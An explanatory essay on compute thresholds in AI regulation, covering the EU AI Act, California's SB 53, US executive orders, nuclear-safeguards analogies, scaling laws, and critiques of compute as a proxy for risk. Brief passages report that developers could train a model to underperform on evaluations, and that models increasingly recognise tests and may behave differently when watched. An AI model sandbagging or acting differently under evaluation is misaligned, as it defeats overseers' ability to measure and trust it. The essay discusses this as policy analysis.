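The Commission has explained how it chose a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, which its guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose and therefore subject to basic duties on documentation and copyright. Officials looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The threshold is a round number near the bottom of that range. It reflects how much compute developers typically use to train a model of a certain size, and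 is not based on harm.

In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. One had reported crossing the EU threshold of 10^25, with Inflection-2, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above it. The EU threshold thus covered the most advanced models that existed, while the American one would apply only to the next generation. Renting the chips for a training run would have cost about $7 million at the EU threshold and $70 million at the American one, on an optimistic assumption about prices. At fourfold growth a year, training compute would take about 20 months to rise from the EU threshold to the American one.

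At the same growth rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would have increased nearly thirtyfold by December 2026, well past both thresholds. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cites a similar projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as those of 2023.

This is a particular problem for the EU because the AI Act defines the capabilities it is concerned with as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a model just above 10^25 fits that definition less well, even if it is as dangerous as it was in 2024. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces.

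In the 2023 US executive order, 10^26 operations was a temporary threshold until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions and began updating them regularly. President Trump revoked the order before that happened. But California and New York both use the order's wording, "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", to define a frontier model, so the threshold now has a firmer legal basis than it had originally. The IAEA's significant quantities were also provisional when the agency accepted them in 1977.

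California's legislators made the compute threshold in SB 53 harder to change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but they removed that power to satisfy opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can make them. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds meet those criteria much better than any test of what a model can do.

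### From uranium to chips

Researchers were comparing compute with nuclear material months before the first of these thresholds. IAEA inspectors count the plutonium and uranium needed for a weapon before one is built, because these materials are hard to make and possible to measure. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few countries can manufacture and which developers have to book in advance. The AI Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, relies on this advance planning when it sets the two-week deadline for notice, since a company that plans its compute beforehand can tell during training that a model will exceed the threshold.

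*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how governments might check one another's compliance with AI treaties. Baker expected AI inspections to share several difficulties with nuclear ones. Inspectors would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch well-funded cheats, and verify a whole country's stock of equipment that has mostly innocent uses. The main difference was that governments accept intrusive and expensive nuclear inspections because they fear nuclear weapons, while in 2023 AI was a low priority for most of them. Baker thought this could change as the risks became more pressing.

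Other writers began by drafting rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA, which would receive automatic reports from chips and agree limits on training and running models. The agency could lower the limits when better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

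*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. In addition to the cap on training runs, the draft bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

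*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) is more doubtful about the comparison. It points out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and argues that no equivalent method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. This is true of a model's behaviour but less true of the chips, which inspectors can count and might be able to show were in use for a given time. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that governments could verify a compute limit, but it casts more doubt on the claim that a verified limit would keep them safe.

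### Checking a training run

Inspectors who doubt last year's plutonium figure can weigh the material again, because it is still there. Looking at a chip doesn't show what it computed in the past, so one used for three months in a secret training run looks the same as one used for weather forecasting. Inspectors would therefore need to verify how chips were used as well as count them.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check the training runs that developers declare. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind built in 2022.) A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its parameters among many chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a compact fingerprint of the parameters on that chip, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would later pick chips at random,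 read the fingerprints, and ask the owner to show which declared run each one came from. They would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, because otherwise a government could use unregistered ones.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for opening cans of plutonium. At the speeds the Commission assumes, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 20,000 H100 chips for just under four months. If a country has 400,000 such chips, a secret run of this size uses one in twenty. Inspectors who check 45 chips at random then have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one from the run, provided every chip in the run holds a usable fingerprint. If chips become twice as fast, the same run needs 10,000 of them, and inspectors would have to check 91 from a stock of the same size to have the same chance. Shavit notes that better algorithms have the same effect, because a developer can reach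 a given capability with fewer chips.

A government could also use a few thousand chips for well over a year, much as it might divert plutonium a little at a time. Saving fingerprints more often would help catch this, but the chips in a training run work in step, so when one pauses to save a fingerprint, the others may have to wait. Shavit wants chips to save fingerprints only as often as needed to catch large runs.

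Existing law contains nothing like this. Developers estimate their own compute, and the Commission can ask for their documents. In safeguards terms, regulators have the operator's books but no seals, cameras or inspectors. A treaty between rival governments would need much more, but this arrangement may be good enough for now, since a company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to deal with the Commission anyway, and the cloud companies that rent out chips have their own records.

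### The first-filter defence

Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually lowers a model's error in predicting its training data, lower error usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and the last also depends on who uses the model and how well society can cope with misuse.

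Defenders of training-compute thresholds treat them as a first filter. A regulator cannot study every model, so it needs an easy way to set aside the great majority, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The few that remain then go through slower and better tests, which determine what precautions the developer must take. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it poses, although reaching that number does not in itself make the platform dangerous.

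A good filter has to work early, and most alternatives to compute thresholds do not. Regulators can test what a model does only once it exists, and a developer could train it to do badly on the tests. But a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model, at least with the methods available at the time.

The duties attached to a compute threshold should therefore be light, or at least reversible. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold to require companies to notify the government and evaluate their models. They would also allow some immediate precautions, such as stronger security, if the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. Nearly all the duties in the table fit this description. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks goes further, but developers can contest the presumption behind it. Heim and Koessler also hoped the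 detailed codes would tie particular measures to test results.

American federal policy has since moved from compute to capability. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes some similarities with the order he had revoked, but the new one identifies "covered frontier models" by their capability in cyber operations. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may have their models assessed against a classified benchmark and may then give the government early access. The order rules out mandatory licensing. A benchmark measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations does. But a company cannot be sure of the result before it trains the model, and outsiders cannot check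 the result if the benchmark is classified.

### Compute thresholds and significant quantities

The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter resembles the IAEA's defence of the significant quantity. Officials use both figures to decide where to direct their effort, but neither measures danger directly. The IAEA warns against confusing the significant quantity with a critical mass. Heim and Koessler similarly warn regulators against using training compute alone to decide which precautions a model needs.

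Significant quantities and training-compute thresholds serve different purposes. A state under comprehensive safeguards must account for all its plutonium, apart from a small exempted amount. The significant quantity determines how many cans inspectors open, not whether they visit. If the figure is too high, they still have a fair chance of noticing a loss below it.

A compute threshold determines whether a regulator examines a model at all. In California, a developer whose only model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53 and need not tell the state about the model. The closer nuclear equivalents are the amounts that states may exempt from safeguards, or the boundaries between security categories, where a few grams can change a site's duties. The EU's system is less abrupt, because basic duties begin at 10^23 operations and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25.

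For the same reason, a filter's threshold should err on the low side. Later tests can release a harmless model that the filter catches, with only some extra paperwork, but a dangerous model that it misses will not face those tests. Heim and Koessler recognise that a low threshold catches too much and a high one too little, but they don't say which is preferable. Their division of labour between the filter and later tests seems to favour the lower threshold, provided that the first duties stay light.

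Critics can also test the significant quantity against its definition. The IAEA defines it by the possibility of making an explosive, so Cochran and Paine could argue that 8 kilograms was too high. The compute laws do not link their thresholds to a harm in this way. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not state that such an incident becomes possible, or can no longer be ruled out, at 10^26 operations. Someone who thinks the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^27 can argue about costs and about which companies it would cover, but cannot show that 10^26 fails to meet a standard set in the law.

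The defence that a compute threshold is only a first filter cannot justify the caps in the proposed treaties, because a developer who reaches a cap has to stop, and a model that might have passed a later test is never built. Scher and colleagues instead argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that governments should therefore halt the most dangerous work until it can go ahead safely. On that view, a cap is justified even if it stops many harmless models, but its drafters still have to explain why training runs just below it are safe enough to allow.

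## Why training compute does not fix what an AI system can do

An engineer can explain why a tank with slightly less uranium than its limit is safe. Physicists have measured how much uranium goes critical in such tanks, the calculated k-effective is below 1 by more than the known error, and nobody can duplicate the uranium. To defend a training-compute limit in the same way, a regulator would need a law that links compute to dangerous abilities, a point on it where danger begins, experiments that show how wrong the law can be, and a way to stop the finished model from spreading. Researchers have a reliable law for compute, but it doesn't predict danger.

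### What scaling laws predict

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers score it by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. If that probability is p, the loss on the token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over a long text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

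A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built Chinchilla, published this one in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.820. If the developer doubles both parameters and tokens, the compute rises to 1.44 × 10^26, past the American thresholds, and the loss falls by 1.3 percent to 1.796. The loss falls gradually, with no step at 10^26.

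The formula does not show whether the larger model can find a security flaw or help someone grow a virus. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that on some of these, performance improved again only when the models were made even larger.

Rival companies supplied more direct evidence in late 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI developer OpenAI, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with the loss curve of Anthropic, a competitor. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists several OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on an index of general capability:

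| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, so they are not comparable with the 1.820 above. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

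Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Scaling laws for pre-training do not cover this stage, so even a perfect forecast of loss from compute would still leave a wide range of abilities possible for the model.

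### The same ability for less compute

Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given loss with fewer operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

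A fixed threshold ages quickly at that rate. Suppose that in October 2023, when President Biden signed the American order, some dangerous ability took exactly 10^26 operations. After three years, or 36 months, the compute needed would have halved 4.5 times:

10^26 ÷ 2^4.5 = 4.4 × 10^24

| Compute needed halves every | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
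| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |

In all three cases, a model with the dangerous ability would be well under the American thresholds, and at the central estimate it would also be under the EU's. According to Heim and Koessler, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Combined with the eight-month halving in the computation needed, that would cut the price of a $70 million training run to a little over $1 million in three years. The significant quantity also becomes outdated as weapon-making skill spreads, but over decades.

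The eight-month rate is an average, and actual progress included large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces the gains to particular inventions. The largest gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind current language models. That switch accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, counted on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains also depend on scale. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, all the progress combined may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20. A regulator who lowered a threshold on a fixed schedule would therefore be too strict in years with little progress and too lenient after a breakthrough.

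OpenAI's figures may include such a jump. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed them for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

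Loss can fall because of better algorithms, more compute or both, so the break in OpenAI's loss trend does not by itself measure algorithmic progress. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Two broad capability indexes show no break at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, and using it better could raise test scores while loss hardly changes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pre-training improved abruptly, but weak evidence about how much less compute its next model will need.

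### Work done after training

A reasoning model such as o1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can improve the answer by letting it write more steps or try several times. This uses more compute at run time, which does not count towards a training threshold. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that run-time compute could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it, which threatens the whole approach of using training thresholds.

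Heim and Koessler accept that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, even though its training compute is well below the American thresholds.

Run-time compute also has limits. Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount, because methods for using extra run-time compute tend to plateau, and researchers need time to get past each plateau. But Ord also cites a test in which performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time that reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and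 more run-time compute arrived together. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, so these methods may improve scores on it less.

Legislators could add run-time compute to the total, but the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The same model might fall below the threshold at a hospital that asks it short questions and above it at a laboratory that lets it work for a week. The developer could not know at release which customers would exceed it. Ord suggests that a second, lower threshold on training compute for some systems might rescue the approach, but he still regards run-time compute as a big challenge to it.

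### Distillation and copied weights

In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model at great expense, has it answer millions of questions, and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU can still regulate a student trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. The American state thresholds do not include this alternative.

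A trained model can be copied without repeating the training. The trained parameters, or weights, of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one ordinary drive. Anyone who copies the file has a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so the copy could generate a billion tokens with about 8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/45,000 of the number used in training.

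A careful enough stocktaking will show that plutonium has been stolen, but it won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the owner still has the original. Chips are much more like plutonium in this respect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report with an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium, lists the features that make compute attractive to regulators: inspectors can detect and quantify it, governments can deny people access to it, and few companies supply it. These are features of the hardware and its use. A stolen model has none of them, though it still needs some chips to run on.

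### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even a loose link between compute and ability could justify a sharp compute threshold if dangerous abilities appeared all at once. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as "emergent" if smaller models lacked them and larger models had them. On simple arithmetic, for instance, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, at about 2 × 10^22 training operations for GPT-3 and about 10^23 for Google's LaMDA.

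Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time passes about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 percent per digit it passes 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent 35 percent, and at 99 percent 90 percent. The score seems to jump even though the model's skill improves smoothly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, most of the jumps they examined became gradual improvements.

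Schaeffer and colleagues seem right about the statistics, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A network attack that gets nine steps out of ten right may achieve nothing. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about self-driving cars, which have to avoid crashes, not just come close to avoiding them. A smoother measure could in principle give warning of a jump, but someone has to find the right measure first.

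Criticality is also a sharp outcome of a quantity that changes smoothly. K-effective rises gradually as an operator adds uranium, but each generation of the chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by it. After 1,000 generations, a k-effective of 0.99 leaves 0.004 percent of the original neutrons, while 1.01 multiplies them about 21,000 times. A task with many steps magnifies small differences in skill in much the same way. But the turning point of a chain reaction is a k-effective of 1 for every fissile material in every vessel, whereas the turning point for a model depends on the task. A model that must get every step right needs about 93 percent reliability per step to succeed half the time at a ten-step task, and about 99.3 percent at a hundred-step task. The arithmetic results suggest that the amount of compute needed to reach the turning point also differs between families of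 models.

Later work has not made the turning points much easier to predict. In 2024 Schaeffer and other colleagues examined why forecasts of particular test scores remained poor when forecasts of loss were good. On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right answer more probability than before and still fail, because a wrong answer has gained even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

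The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually as training compute grows has limited bearing on compute thresholds. If they appear suddenly, each does so at its own level of compute, and nobody has shown that a dangerous one appears at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If they appear gradually, no jump in ability marks where a threshold should go.

Benchmark experiments on systems known to be exactly critical show how far off a criticality code is. Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities cannot be checked this way, because no researcher can point to a model that is only just capable of causing a catastrophe. Researchers can measure how well a scaling law predicts loss and how well a model does on a test, but the error in predicting actual danger from either is unknown.

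### A critical point in AI research

The closest candidate for an AI version of criticality is AI research itself. If AI systems improve AI, each improvement makes the next one faster to find, and the process might sustain itself. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared this to a chain reaction. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k-effective of about 1.0006, and its reaction would have died out at 0.9994.

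Economists' models of research contain a number that plays a similar part, usually written r. It is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose that AI systems have taken over all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and researchers' output rises in line with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the pace of research, but the next doubling also takes more work, by a factor of 2^(1/r). So:

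time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes eight months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 7.1 months | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 4.0 months | 2.8 months |

Progress keeps slowing when r is below 1, and when r is above 1 it keeps accelerating until the easy discoveries run out and r falls. Unlike the choice between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the value 1 follows from the mathematics, so it is a real threshold if the model is right.

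Nobody knows r. In 2025 the research group Forethought estimated it at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and if it is 3.6, each takes about 60 percent as long. Criticality analysts, by comparison, worry about a bias of 0.005 in k-effective.

Physicists can measure k-effective because they can build an assembly, approach the critical point in small steps, and repeat the experiment. With a steady source of neutrons, a subcritical assembly multiplies them by about 1 ÷ (1 − k-effective), which is 10 when k-effective is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The neutron readings climb as physicists add material, and a simple graph of those readings shows where the critical point will be before anyone reaches it.

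Researchers have no fully automated laboratory in which to measure r, so they infer it from the history of human research. To do this, they need to know how fast algorithms improved and how much effort the improvement took. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 5 to 14 months, but could not narrow the range further. Researchers must also assume that the relation between effort and improvement will hold when AI systems replace people. It may not, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a shortage of chips would hold back even very fast researchers.

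Signs of acceleration inside AI companies are just as hard to interpret. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, Thomas Kwa estimates that AI has made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. He infers this, under standard economic assumptions, from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Little can be inferred about r from this, because r depends on whether the extra productivity leads to proportionally more discoveries. The break in OpenAI's loss curve could be an early effect of such feedback or the end of a two-year technical problem.

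A better estimate of r would still not justify a training-compute threshold, because r describes a whole research system of people, chips and models, while the laws count the operations used to train one model. A company could pass the critical point with a model trained using just under 10^26 operations, or stay below it with a model trained using many more.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

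Hooker (2024), then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models were improving fast enough to overtake much larger ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the best daily scores of models with under 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion.

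Comparing models by parameters exaggerates the difference in compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3, the better model, therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it has only about a twenty-second of the parameters. A compute threshold set between the two would still cover the weaker model and miss the better one.

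Hooker's best test case is the American order's separate, lower threshold for biological models. One model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming noticeably more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set, and at least two models with biological skills fell outside the definition for this reason. Hooker also pointed out that a product may combine several models that are each under the limit, and that safety training can make a model less dangerous without changing its total compute much. The European Commission's later guidelines settle many questions about what to count, but they can't make the total a reliable measure of danger.

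Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, since compute only has to correlate with capability to serve as a first filter. They see better algorithms as a general advance that everyone shares, not as a form of evasion. They expected the correlation to weaken gradually, leaving regulators time to respond. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 suggest that this pattern has become less reliable since reasoning models arrived. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that asking a developer to register does little harm if the model turns out to be safe.

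These replies are convincing for light duties such as registration, but they depend on regulators updating the numbers, and it isn't obvious which way the numbers should move. A legislature worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10^26 should fall to 4.4 × 10^24 after three years. A legislature that wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow fourfold a year, the same threshold should rise to 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, more than 1,400 times the lower figure.

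Lowering the threshold would also add to a caseload that is growing anyway. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises the EU for letting the Commission change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. This makes updates quicker, but the Commission still has to decide which of the two purposes comes first.

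### Other places to draw the line

Hooker proposed a threshold set at a fixed percentile of the models released each year, so that it adjusts automatically, and an index that combines several measures instead of relying on compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer based on Hooker's essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds. A percentile threshold would keep the caseload manageable. But a developer could not be sure before training whether a model would fall in the top few percent, and if ordinary models became dangerous, the threshold would still cover only the top few percent.

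Another option is effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by a factor that accounts for better algorithms. A run of 10^25 operations with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2023 would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Because the rate of algorithmic progress is disputed, two analysts could accept the same count of operations and reach effective totals many times apart.

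Capability tests measure what a system can do directly, without inferring it from training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds for compute, capability and risk, and argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Many developers already set their own capability thresholds, and the American order of June 2026 classifies models by a test of their cyber abilities. A test can reveal what run-time reasoning and distillation have added if the testers use those methods too.

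Tests have limits too, and cannot rule out dangers that nobody thought to test for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Another METR note reports that recent models are also getting better at distinguishing tests of their ability from tests of their behaviour, often because the test environment looks fake. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

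Legislators can also regulate the developer. California and New York already combine compute thresholds with company size. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further and regulating companies by how much they spend on AI research. A company could not escape such a rule by distilling its best model into a smaller one, and the rule would cover models used only inside the company. But it would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, and anyone who runs a copied model.

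In the newest proposal, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Better pre-training algorithms would not make a limit on loss outdated, because a developer who reached it with a tenth of the compute would still have to stop.

Kaplan objects that a limit on pre-training perplexity would miss gains from reinforcement learning and would push developers towards that method, which may be more dangerous. Developers could also shift the perplexity figure by changing how they train or measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite,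 however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The three also warn that unused discoveries would pile up during a pause and allow a sudden leap if a company broke the agreement. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and developers could add to it later.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate comes from a period without a cap, and developers who could no longer improve pre-training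 would presumably put more effort into everything else.
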